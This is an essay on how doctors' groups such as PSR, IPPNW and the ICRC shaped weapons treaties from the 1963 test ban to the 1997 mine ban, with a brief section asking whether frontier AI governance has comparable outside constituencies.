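# How physicians' organisations influenced weapons treaties, and whether AI governance has comparable outside groups

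## Weapons treaties, doctors and the meaning of influence

Since the early 1960s, organisations of doctors have campaigned against nuclear testing, nuclear war, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and landmines. Over the same period, governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests (1963), conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993), bans on blinding lasers (1995) and anti-personnel mines (1997), and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) in 2017, which has been in force since 2021.

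The campaigning doctors were an outside constituency, meaning an organised group that seeks a say in how governments control a technology it neither builds nor commands. Such a group's leverage is whatever lets it change what governments sign, ratify or obey.

A physicians' organisation is any body of doctors acting together on public questions. Some are campaign groups. Boston doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in 1961, and the American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race*, dates the profession's prominence in the campaign against nuclear weapons from that year. American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980. PSR is its US affiliate, and IPPNW counted affiliates in 56 countries in 2024. Physicians for Human Rights (PHR) uses medical examination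 to document abuses and weapon injuries. Professional associations, such as the American Medical Association (AMA), represent doctors generally, and weapons are one subject among many. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) fits neither description. It runs war hospitals and employs surgeons, but it also promotes the law of war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), it describes its mandate as preventing suffering in armed conflict by strengthening that law.

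### How a weapons treaty comes about

Most weapons treaties go through the same overlapping stages. Someone persuades governments that a weapon deserves their attention, and evidence accumulates about what it does. States negotiate and adopt a text, which becomes binding law through signature, ratification and entry into force. States then have the long task of complying with it.

The 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a convenient example because two ICRC officials who had sat in its delegation at the final negotiation wrote up each stage within months. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that more than 40 states already favoured a total ban when a review conference in Geneva closed without one in May 1996. Canada then invited the willing states to Ottawa that October. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by closing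 the meeting with a request that every government return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. The ICRC's president immediately backed him, as did the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups. Two months later the UN General Assembly urged states to negotiate such a treaty, by 157 votes to none with 10 abstentions.

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, and governments argued over successive versions in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Outside groups changed the wording at this stage. Existing law defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near or touched it. The ICRC feared that a state could claim some other primary purpose for what was plainly an anti-personnel mine. At the Vienna meeting in February 1997, the ICRC and the ICBL asked delegates to delete "primarily".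 Opinion at the meeting was about evenly split, but Austria's next draft, in March, omitted the word, and it stayed out. The final treaty also includes the ICRC's proposal for a ten-year deadline to clear mined land, with extensions for states that need them. The negotiators refused other requests, such as putting a duty to help mine victims into the treaty's first article.

Adopting a treaty only fixes its wording. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Signature normally does not bind a state to the treaty's terms, although a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification does bind the state, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval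 at home and pass any necessary laws. The treaty usually sets the conditions for its entry into force, often a fixed number of ratifications.

Governments may sign a treaty long before they ratify it. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the Ottawa treaty, but only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it immediately. The treaty would take effect six months after the 40th ratification, and by the end of April 1998 it had 11. The ICRC had wanted a lower threshold and reminded delegates that the 1949 Geneva Conventions took effect after two ratifications. Ratification is decided nationally, often in parliament, so a national medical association that had no part in the negotiations can still lobby its own legislators.

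Outsiders can also gain influence by helping to monitor compliance. The Ottawa treaty requires each state to report on its stockpiles and minefields and provides for fact-finding missions when doubts arise. Maslen and Herby expected a "citizen-based monitoring mechanism" to work alongside the official one. Doctors could contribute to it, since a surgeon who treats a fresh mine wound may be looking at evidence of a violation. Outsiders have much less to work with under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few others. It has no verification or enforcement machinery, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*.

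### Forums where one state can block, and conferences that vote

The review conference that failed to ban mines in 1996 was a CCW meeting, and the CCW works by consensus. One country can therefore stop a proposal that all the others support, as Human Rights Watch (2021) complained after a few states held up work on incendiary and autonomous weapons. Acheson (2022) reports in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* that Russia's delegation alone overrode the priorities of nearly everyone else in November 2022. Human Rights Watch and Acheson both campaign for stricter treaties and have no patience with the CCW. But the ICRC's officials, who valued the CCW and wanted to keep it, drew much the same lesson from the mines talks.

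The consensus rule is weaker in law than in practice. The CCW's founders never agreed on a voting procedure, so they took no votes. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, cites a 1995 opinion from the UN's legal office that this set no rule for later meetings, which remain free to choose another procedure. The brief recommends aiming for consensus and falling back on a two-thirds vote.

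The mine ban's final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, could decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus proved impossible. Only states that had already endorsed the aim of a total ban could vote. Of the 156 states at the Brussels meeting that June, 97 had done so. The others could attend as observers, with the same status as the ICRC and the ICBL. The United States asked for an exception covering Korea and another for mines packed into mixed weapons systems. Australia wanted to exempt mines that could harm only combatants. The conference refused all three requests and finished before its scheduled three weeks were up. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked agreement until it got its exceptions or the talks collapsed.

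The drawback is that states that object do not join. The United States did not sign the mine ban, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW, which states also negotiated outside any consensus forum. Human Rights Watch (2022) nonetheless treats both treaties, along with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, as models for future negotiations. During the 2013 arms trade talks, the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (2013) argued that a state uses its sovereignty properly when it decides whether to ratify a treaty, and abuses it when it prevents the treaty from existing. Australia had taken the opposite view in 1997, when it sought a treaty that everyone would join and suggested that the Ottawa text might prove a "permanent partial solution".

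The ICRC answered at the Vienna meeting that no major treaty on the law of war began with universal membership. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and most states came to observe the ban anyway. The disagreement is about whether a rule restrains countries that never accepted it. If it does, a campaign needs only to win over enough middle powers, and outsiders can reach their governments far more easily than they can reach the general staff of a great power.

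### The unnecessary suffering rule

Doctors had an advantage in these negotiations that most campaigners lack, because an old rule of the law of war depends on a medical question. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page in a Swedish law database, Russia's military invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on striking something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. A version modified in 1867 also exploded on soft targets, which in practice meant people. The Russian government did not want to use the new bullet or let any rival benefit from it, so it proposed a ban.

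The resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* argues that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling the greatest possible number of men is enough for that. It concludes that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond this object and are therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. The ban covered only explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grammes, applied only in wars between the parties, and lapsed as soon as an outside state joined the fighting.

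The argument's influence outlasted the ban's. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 restated it as a general prohibition on arms that cause unnecessary suffering, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeated the prohibition. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *General Principles on the Use of Weapons*, conclude that it is now customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states. Customary law binds governments whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

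Applying the rule means weighing the injuries a weapon causes against its military purpose. Officers can judge the purpose, but judging the injuries takes surgeons and pathologists. The rule's medical content is clear in the ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury*, which includes in the prohibition weapons that inevitably cause serious permanent disability or death. Hospital records can show how many of the wounded die, whether the survivors recover and whether a field hospital can treat the wound. The CCW's first protocol is close to a purely medical rule, since it bans weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

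The rule has limits as a tool for doctors. It mainly protects combatants, because other rules cover harm to civilians. Nobody has defined how much suffering is too much, and Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, calls the rule's meaning unclear despite the ICRC's attempts to supply objective criteria. Governments also dislike what the rule implies about their past conduct. Austria's first draft of the mine ban outlawed mines because they were "excessively injurious" and indiscriminate. Some delegations objected that this implied every state that had ever laid mines had broken the law, and the next draft simply prohibited their use. The treaty's preamble still includes the principle, but without implying that past use was illegal.

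Many campaigns used medical evidence without relying on the rule. IPPNW's central claim was that no meaningful medical response to a nuclear war would be possible. This is humanitarian framing, which means arguing about a weapon from its effects on people and health services rather than its military use.

### Three tests of influence

A campaign that comes before a treaty may have influenced it a great deal or not at all. Three tests help to tell which, but none is sufficient alone.

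The timing test is whether the doctors acted before governments moved. It is the easiest test to apply, because conferences, reports and votes have dates. But it is easy to read too much into the result, since people who act early may only have noticed sooner where events were heading. For landmines, 40 or more governments already wanted a ban by May 1996, so the question becomes what happened in the years before that spring and who had persuaded those governments.

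The credit test is whether officials or documents acknowledge the doctors' part, and it matters a good deal who is speaking. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), a joint editorial by editors of medical journals, credits health professionals under IPPNW's leadership with helping to end the Cold War arms race, but three of its writers were from IPPNW. IPPNW's own website quotes David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as saying that the organisation "made medical reality a part of political reality". Lange was at least a politician, but he needed little persuading, since he led a country without nuclear weapons whose government had barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports. Thanks from a negotiator who had resisted the doctors would be stronger evidence of their influence, as would a phrase in a treaty that someone can trace to a medical submission.

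Maslen and Herby attribute the success at Oslo to political will, the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, and the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi. They also describe the sympathetic governments, the ICBL and the ICRC as playing complementary parts. They do not list doctors separately, although the ICRC's surgeons may have helped to create the political will.

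The last test is whether the result would probably have come about without the outside groups. The answer is always a judgement, based on how close governments already were to that result, whether the weapon still mattered to the armies that held it, and what other pressures favoured the same outcome. For example, the ICRC asked for the word "primarily" to be deleted, and it was. This is only partial evidence of the ICRC's influence, because in the months after Vienna more and more of the states leading the process came to want a clearer definition, and some of them might have done so without the ICRC. A group can also have a smaller kind of influence by changing a treaty's date or wording, even if the treaty would have existed without it.

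### Frontier AI and the search for an equivalent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. A few companies build most of these systems, whereas states held most of the weapons covered by the treaties above.

People ask whether frontier AI has an equivalent of the physicians' organisations because many of those worried about it already compare it with nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by AI experts and public figures, places the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 a group of doctors and public health specialists, including IPPNW members, likened AI to the nuclear threat of the 1980s, according to Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023). BMJ Group (2023), which published their article,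 reported that they wanted health professionals to sound the alarm.

In May 2025 Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner writing for other family doctors, complained that his profession had paid almost no attention to the threat from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most kinds of mental work (Armitage 2025, *Artificial general intelligence*). In September 2026 he and two colleagues launched Physicians for AI Safety. Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*, reprints a letter in which Armitage asks another physician to sign the group's one-sentence statement.

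Outside groups other than doctors could also influence AI governance. Union bodies, Christian leaders and parents' groups all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). People worried about AI disagree about whether they should want such allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that a popular movement would escape its founders' control and make the policy debate worse.

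## Boston doctors, children's teeth and the 1963 test ban

The earliest of these treaties is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. By then, two groups that included American doctors had begun studying the dangers of nuclear weapons. One, in Boston, estimated what a nuclear war would do to a city, and the other, in St Louis, measured how much fallout from the tests was ending up in children. Popular accounts give both groups, especially the one in St Louis, a large part in the treaty.

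### A study group in a Boston suburb

In March 1961 Roy Menninger, a psychiatrist in training, persuaded two heart specialists, Bernard Lown and Sidney Alexander, a junior colleague in Lown's laboratory, to hear a talk by Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who had won the 1959 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament. The two remembered the talk differently. Lown, in his memoir *Prescription For Survival*, recalls a warning that the arms race would lead to a war that ended life on earth. Alexander (2013), in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR)*, recalls a talk about fallout, radioactive strontium in infants' teeth and a government with few answers for worried parents.

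The group that Lown gathered in his living room in Newton set out to study both subjects, but it published mainly on war. It met every two weeks, and within six months it had about a dozen regular members, nearly half of them psychiatrists. They knew almost nothing about nuclear weapons at the start. They called themselves Physicians for Social Responsibility, elected Lown president, and by December 1961 had drafted a set of articles for the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

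Joseph Garland, the journal's editor, refused them at first. He thought the subject political, and he joked that the conservative Massachusetts Medical Society, which owned the journal, would fire him. Then he read the manuscripts over a weekend and changed his mind. Alexander adds that Garland had to resist strong opposition on his editorial board. PSR needed the journal's authority because a dozen doctors with no background in weapons had little of their own. The four papers appeared on 31 May 1962 as *The Medical Consequences of Thermonuclear War*. Boston's two leading newspapers ran the findings on their front pages, and by Lown's count military personnel made close to 600 requests for reprints.

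### Seventeen hundred patients for each doctor

The doctors took their war scenario from hearings that a congressional subcommittee held in 1959 on an imagined attack with 263 bombs, totalling 1,446 megatons, on 70 cities and 154 military bases. Time reported the official estimate that 23 million Americans would die outright and another 25.9 million would be fatally injured, so anyone who read a news magazine could have known the scale. A secret government study of 1958, described by the National Security Archive, had estimated a similar toll of 50 million dead, but assumed about twice as many bombs. The PSR group applied the 1959 scenario to Boston, where its members worked, and asked how many doctors would be left.

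According to Lown, Massachusetts would be hit by ten weapons totalling 56 megatons. *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018), a history published by Harvard Medical School's magazine, describes the two that would most affect Boston: a 20-megaton bomb exploding at ground level in the city and an 8-megaton bomb at Hanscom Air Force Base, to the north-west. Even deep blast shelters would collapse within four miles of the first bomb, and most of the area's medical facilities and staff were within that distance. Lown had his twelve-year-old daughter count the hospital beds in the blast, fire and radiation zones, and she had nightmares for years.

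In its best-known calculation, the group expected 650 of Greater Boston's roughly 6,500 doctors to be alive, unhurt and able to work. Each would have roughly 1,700 acutely injured people to treat, which implies about 1.1 million injured in all. A doctor working twenty hours a day and spending ten minutes on each patient would see 120 a day and need just over 14 days to see all 1,700. The group estimated 8 to 14 days, and eight days corresponds to a little under 1,000 patients per doctor. Either way, most of the fatally injured would die without seeing a doctor, even for pain relief.

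Lown and Miller give different casualty totals, but the argument works equally well with either. Miller gives two million immediate deaths and one million injured, in a metropolitan population of between 3.3 and 3.7 million. Lown gives a population of 2,875,000, of whom a million die at once, a million are fatally injured and half a million have injuries they would probably survive. Dividing the injured among 650 doctors gives each about 1,500 patients by Miller's figures and about 2,300 by Lown's.

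It is less clear that the argument works with a much smaller ratio. An article in a family doctors' journal, *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (1982), put the ratio at nearly 200 acutely injured survivors per doctor. At ten minutes each, a doctor could see all of them within two twenty-hour days. But the same article expected few hospitals with X-ray or laboratory facilities, almost no drugs, and no working transport or sanitation. Lown's group likewise assumed no blood, plasma, oxygen or beds, and it expected epidemics to kill more than a third of the survivors within a year. The loss of supplies and facilities supports the conclusion more strongly than the ratio does.

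Supporters of civil defence did not accept that the loss would be so complete. A University of Chicago contribution to *The American Community Looks at Civil Defense* proposed setting up emergency stations around the edge of each bombed area and sending serious cases to undamaged hospitals farther out. That plan is sensible if one city is bombed. The PSR group assumed that Boston could expect no outside help, which is reasonable if 70 cities have been bombed. So the disagreement was largely about the size of the war, on which doctors had no special knowledge.

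Lown and his co-authors Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger concluded that because medicine could not treat the injured, physicians must explore "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war". Doctors try to prevent diseases they cannot cure, and this reasoning made a subject that Garland had called political part of a doctor's ordinary duty. IPPNW later built its case on this argument, and the American College of Physicians (1982) adopted the position that no adequate medical preparation for nuclear war was possible. Forrow and Blair (1998) quote the World Health Organization's 1987 conclusion that primary prevention was the only approach to treatment, and use the same reasoning to urge doctors to campaign against the risk of an accidental launch.

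But the argument does not explain how to prevent a nuclear war. A general who believes that a large arsenal deters attack also thinks he is practising prevention. Garland seems to have noticed this, since his editorial warned that prevention would not come "unilaterally, by abjection". The 1962 papers did bear on one policy of the time, fallout shelters. According to their calculations, people sheltering within 15 miles of the explosion would probably be crushed by falling buildings or suffocate as the fires used up the oxygen. Lown believes this ended the craze for home shelters. The papers had much less to do with test explosions, and a test ban would not remove any of the warheads aimed at Boston.

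### Strontium in baby teeth

The St Louis work was about the nuclear tests. Every nuclear explosion produces strontium-90, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of about 29 years. Winds carry it a long way, and rain brings it down on pasture, where cows eat it with the grass and pass it into their milk. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so children who drink the milk deposit some of it in their growing bones and teeth. There it keeps irradiating the surrounding tissue, including the bone marrow.

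Researchers could not readily take bone samples from thousands of healthy children, but they could collect the baby teeth that children shed. Those teeth form before birth and in infancy, so each one keeps a rough record of the strontium present while it was growing. The survey's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, called the teeth then falling out an irreplaceable source of information. Children losing teeth in 1958 had been born around 1950, before the first hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1954. As the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money explains, researchers who moved quickly could still collect a baseline from teeth that families were throwing away.

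The Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists, doctors, dentists and other residents, began collecting children's teeth in December 1958 and aimed for 50,000 a year. Louise Reiss, a physician at the city's health department, directed the work. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and parents returned them with a tooth and details about the child. Children received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science", according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. A laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis analysed the teeth. The federal government helped fund this measurement of fallout from its own weapons, and the university records an initial five-year grant of $197,454 from the US Public Health Service.

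Collection continued until 1970. Counts of the total range from over 250,000 teeth to 320,000. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* gives the higher figure and reports that the researchers never used about 100,000 of the teeth. The most often quoted result is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, as reported in St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth* (2021).

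That figure, the survey's most dramatic, cannot have influenced the treaty. Children rarely lose a tooth before they are five or six, so a child born in 1963 had none to send in until about 1969. By the summer of 1963 the survey could have covered only children born up to about 1957. Their teeth did show rising strontium levels, and Alexander dates the public alarm over them to 1961. The survey also measured only exposure and did not follow the children to see who became ill. Officials could accept its findings and still maintain, as the pathologist and government adviser Shields Warren did, that there was no evidence of harm from low-level radiation. Parents tended to disagree once they knew the strontium was in their children's teeth.

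### What moved Kennedy and Khrushchev

Both groups joined the international campaign against nuclear testing late. It began after a 1954 hydrogen bomb test exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles away to severe radiation. Albert Schweitzer, a physician famous for his hospital in Africa, publicly appealed for an end to testing in 1957. *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) says that his appeal swayed Western opinion and that protests and polls then put pressure on President Eisenhower, who halted American tests in 1958. Talks with the Soviet Union on a permanent ban opened in Geneva that October, two months before the tooth survey began and more than two years before PSR existed. The doctors may still have helped revive efforts for a ban after both powers resumed testing in 1961.

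Several accounts credit PSR or the tooth survey with helping to bring about the treaty, but none cites a statement by President Kennedy or one of his negotiators. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014) says the survey persuaded Kennedy to sign. *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (St. Louis Public Radio, 2008) says the teeth and a national rise in childhood cancers convinced him. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Physicians for Global Survival (Canada)* calls PSR's information "crucial" to public pressure for the treaty. Lee and colleagues say more cautiously that PSR and the survey "played a role".

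Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave major credit for the treaty to two other groups, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace. Wiesner was in a position to know, and Lown, who reported his view, had reason to want PSR to get the credit. Lown does have one piece of evidence for PSR's influence. Before the Senate voted, the White House telephoned to suggest that PSR sponsor newspaper advertisements in Midwestern states whose senators opposed the treaty, and PSR did so. The president's staff probably would not have asked unless they thought doctors' names could move voters. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, so the advertisements probably did not decide the outcome.

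Women Strike for Peace is only partly a rival explanation, because it used the kind of evidence that the St Louis survey was collecting. Its founders brought tens of thousands of women onto the streets on 1 November 1961, and one of their main complaints was contaminated milk. The chemist Linus Pauling had been campaigning for longer. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and he received the Nobel Peace Prize for that campaign. Kennedy used the health argument in his televised address of 26 July 1963, when he spoke of children with bone cancer and leukaemia, but he also argued that the treaty would ease tension, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit the arms race. The treaty's preamble includes the wish to "put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". That wording reflects the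 fallout campaign, though no one has traced it to a medical submission.

The treaty would probably have come about without the doctors, since the decisive change in the last year was in Moscow. The United States and Britain formally offered a ban on all but underground tests in August 1962, and the Soviet Union turned it down. The Cuban missile crisis two months later frightened both leaders, and Kennedy's message to Khrushchev on the day it ended named a test ban as a priority. Even so, the two sides spent the following spring arguing over a complete ban. Underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. It asked for seven inspections a year, and Moscow would allow three at most. Tests in the air, in space or under water could be detected from outside the country, so a ban that left out underground tests needed no inspections. Khrushchev accepted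 such a ban in July 1963, and Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, then concluded the treaty in less than three weeks.

American doctors and mothers had little influence over Khrushchev, but they helped make fallout a political problem for Kennedy, which gave him a reason to want even a partial ban. They deserve modest credit for the result. The tooth survey deserves more of that credit than the PSR papers, which were about a different subject.

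### Testing moves underground

Allowing underground tests made the treaty possible but limited its effect. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that a vigorous programme of underground tests continued, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Alexander thinks a complete ban might have slowed the arms race considerably, because new weapons are hard to develop without tests. The number of nuclear weapons kept growing until 1986, when, by the AAFP's figures, it passed 70,000.

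The treaty did much better as a public health measure, because it ended most of the fallout. It also removed the part of the nuclear problem that reached people's kitchens. PSR's members drifted away in the later 1960s, which Alexander attributes to détente, the Vietnam War and problems within the United States. One doctor, Richard Feinbloom, maintained the group's non-profit status until Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, led its revival in 1978.

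## American and Soviet doctors against nuclear war, 1980 to 1991

By the end of the 1970s Bernard Lown had concluded that Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), which he started in 1961, had failed. It had reached the public without slowing the arms race, and its members kept being told that nobody could trust the Russians. Lown gave this account in a 1994 interview with the Canadian sociologist Metta Spencer, which appears in her *Lown, Bernard*. He responded by planning an organisation that included Russians. Soviet and American doctors would agree on what a nuclear war would do to people and say so together in both countries, and their cooperation would itself weaken the objection that Russians could not be trusted.

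James Muller, a younger Boston cardiologist who had studied in Moscow and spoke Russian, had arrived at a similar idea. The historian Irwin Abrams used Muller's diaries to reconstruct what followed in *Origins of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1994). In February 1979 Lown wrote to Yevgeny Chazov, a Moscow heart specialist he had known since the 1960s, and in October, after a second letter, he got a favourable reply. The following March, PSR published an open letter to President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in the New York Times. Only Brezhnev answered. His ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told PSR's leaders that Moscow would also support a doctors' conference and would receive an American to discuss it. Helen Caldicott wanted to condemn the White House for not replying. Muller refused to board the plane to Washington until she promised not to,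 because he thought it would make PSR look like a Soviet pawn.

Lown went to Moscow that spring. Chazov liked the idea but did not want to take part, because he expected politics to overwhelm the movement and ruin both their careers. He agreed only after Lown had argued with him for hours. No other Soviet doctor would have been as useful. Chazov was deputy minister of health and one of Brezhnev's physicians, so he could speak without fear of prison, and the people who made Soviet policy were his patients.

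### The Geneva quarrel and the rule against politics

Lown discovered within weeks that Chazov's position had a drawback. He had invited 44 American academics to a meeting in June 1980 and promised them a message of greeting from Soviet colleagues. Sixty-two Soviet medical academicians signed the letter that came. Its first and last pages were friendly, but the middle page blamed the arms race on American imperialism. Lown admits in his memoir that he and his vice-president kept the text from the 32 people who attended and told them only that it contained some unfortunate language. He reasoned that the movement could not exist in the Soviet Union if Chazov defied the party line, or in the United States if Chazov followed it.

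Three doctors from each country met in Geneva that December to look for a solution. Against Lown's advice, Muller insisted on opening with an explanation of how Americans saw the Soviet Union. Lown remembered stacks of press cuttings about labour camps and human rights abuses, while Abrams, following the diary, writes that Muller read from two letters in which American doctors refused to join. One refused because the Soviet government would not listen even to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident. Mikhail Kuzin, a surgeon who had once been Muller's dean in Moscow, shouted that he had not come to hear anti-Soviet propaganda and walked out. Lown spent two hours apologising and explaining before the meeting could resume. At dinner Kuzin told Muller that the Soviet doctors had the same kind of problems at home, which was why both sides had "to stick to the medical path".

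The six founders agreed on four points, according to the Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986). IPPNW would concern itself only with nuclear war. Its members would act out of their professional duty to protect life and health. Doctors from East and West would belong to it and circulate the same facts everywhere. It could recommend steps to prevent a war, but it would take no position on any government's specific policies. The founders also agreed that any criticism of the superpowers would apply to both.

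The rule was a practical bargain, and it worked for about five years. A group can recommend a step without taking sides only as long as both governments accept it or both ignore it, and in 1985 one government accepted and the other refused.

### Congresses, television and a doctor in the Kremlin

IPPNW grew fast. Abrams counts just over 70 delegates from 11 countries at its first congress, held near Washington in March 1981, while IPPNW counts 80 doctors from 12. The fifth congress, in Budapest in 1985, drew more than 840 delegates and observers from 54 countries. Abrams and the Nobel Foundation's 1986 account both put total membership in 1985 at 145,000, and Abrams attributes over 30,000 of these to PSR and over 60,000 to the Soviet affiliate. A later Nobel Foundation summary gives 135,000, including 28,000 Americans and 60,000 Soviets. By either estimate, more than two in five members were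 Soviet. Joining a body that the Soviet leadership approved of carried no risk and may have helped a career, so the Soviet total is a poor guide to how many doctors there cared about the cause.

The congresses gave the doctors an occasion to ask heads of government for messages of support. President Reagan declined in the first years, then sent the 1983 Amsterdam congress a message stating that nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Lown saw this as a break in American policy and thought the White House had tried the line out on IPPNW. But Reagan had used the same words in a radio address in April 1982, just before a national week of events about nuclear war. The Amsterdam congress therefore cannot have pushed him to say it, though the wider movement may well have.

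In June 1982 three American and three Soviet doctors discussed nuclear war for an hour on Soviet television at peak time. They told viewers that the armed forces could not protect them, that civil defence was useless and that military spending was costly, a subject that Soviet broadcasters avoided. IPPNW says the programme was live and unedited and had an audience of 100 million, but Lown told Spencer that it was recorded on the Thursday and shown on the Saturday, and that audience estimates ran from 100 to 150 million. One of the Americans took a copy to New York, where Lown says all three big networks refused to look at it, though IPPNW says it was later shown in the United States. Soviet viewers could not vote their leaders out, so the broadcast matters mostly as evidence of what the leadership had begun to let people hear.

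Chazov could also speak to the leadership directly. Lown describes a speech on nuclear war that Chazov prepared for the party's Central Committee. The staff of Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, rewrote it, but Chazov delivered his original text with encouragement from Konstantin Chernenko, a later Soviet leader. Brezhnev then took the podium and called it the first sensible talk he had heard in a long time. Lown was not there and was unsure of the year. He suggested 1982, but Suslov died that January, so the speech was probably earlier. Even if Lown's account is accurate, Soviet leaders hardly needed persuading that nobody could win a nuclear war. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had agreed on this since the 1970s but kept building missiles.

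In the early 1980s the Defense Department asked civilian hospitals to pledge some 50,000 beds for soldiers flown home from a large conventional war overseas, through the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) and other doctors replied that a war of that size between nuclear powers would probably become nuclear, and that hospitals which signed up would help people believe that medicine could cope. A number of hospitals refused. Others joined, and the government later absorbed the scheme into a disaster system that also covered civilian emergencies, so the refusals did not stop the planning. Still, refusing put more direct pressure on the Pentagon than a lecture or broadcast could, because the Pentagon needed the hospitals' consent. The doctors' case was weakest if the war stayed conventional, because thousands of wounded soldiers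 would then have needed those beds.

### The Nobel Prize and the letter against Sakharov

In October 1985 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded IPPNW the Peace Prize for "spreading authoritative information" and making people aware of the catastrophic consequences of nuclear war. The committee wanted to send a message to the coming Soviet-American summit, so it broke with its custom of letting a winning organisation choose its own representatives and invited Lown and Chazov by name.

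It then emerged that Chazov had signed a 1973 letter by Soviet scientists condemning Sakharov as a "tool for enemy propaganda against the Soviet Union". Sakharov had since won the Peace Prize, and by 1985 he was in his sixth year of internal exile in the closed city of Gorky. The leaders of ten European Christian Democratic parties, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany, asked the committee to reconsider. A former chairman of the committee joined the demonstrators outside the ceremony. The foreword to Lown's memoir quotes the Wall Street Journal's verdict that the committee had hit "a new low".

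IPPNW replied that it had one purpose and left divisive political questions aside so that doctors could agree on the medical facts. Its staff added that Muller and three colleagues had met Sakharov's relatives in Helsinki in 1984, that Muller had examined the heart tracings of Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, and that he had passed two of the family's requests to Chazov. Chazov said he would treat either Sakharov or Bonner. Lown and the committee's chairman, Egil Aarvik, both argued at the ceremony that survival was the most basic human right.

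In 1994 Lown offered a different defence, saying that Chazov had signed because Sakharov had publicly supported American missiles, which any Russian would have seen as treason. The dates do not fit, because Sakharov made his qualified case for a new American missile, the MX, in 1983, ten years after the letter. In 1973 he was warning the West not to accept better relations with Moscow unless the Soviet Union allowed some freedom at home.

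A chance event helped the doctors more than any of these arguments. While reporters in Oslo were pressing Chazov about Sakharov, a Soviet television journalist, Lev Novikov, collapsed with a cardiac arrest. American and Soviet cardiologists kept him alive for twenty minutes until an ambulance brought a defibrillator, and he recovered. Lown told the room that they had just seen a parable of IPPNW, with doctors from both sides saving a man without asking about his politics, and press coverage improved at once.

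Critics also charged more broadly that IPPNW served Soviet policy, and parts of the record support them. The Soviet doctors' 1980 letter was propaganda, and the Americans hid it. Chazov could not publicly criticise his own government, while American members constantly criticised theirs, so the American government received more criticism despite a rule of even-handedness. The best evidence against the charge is the history of the nuclear test halt. If Lown's account is right, the doctors supported a halt several months before the Soviet government did.

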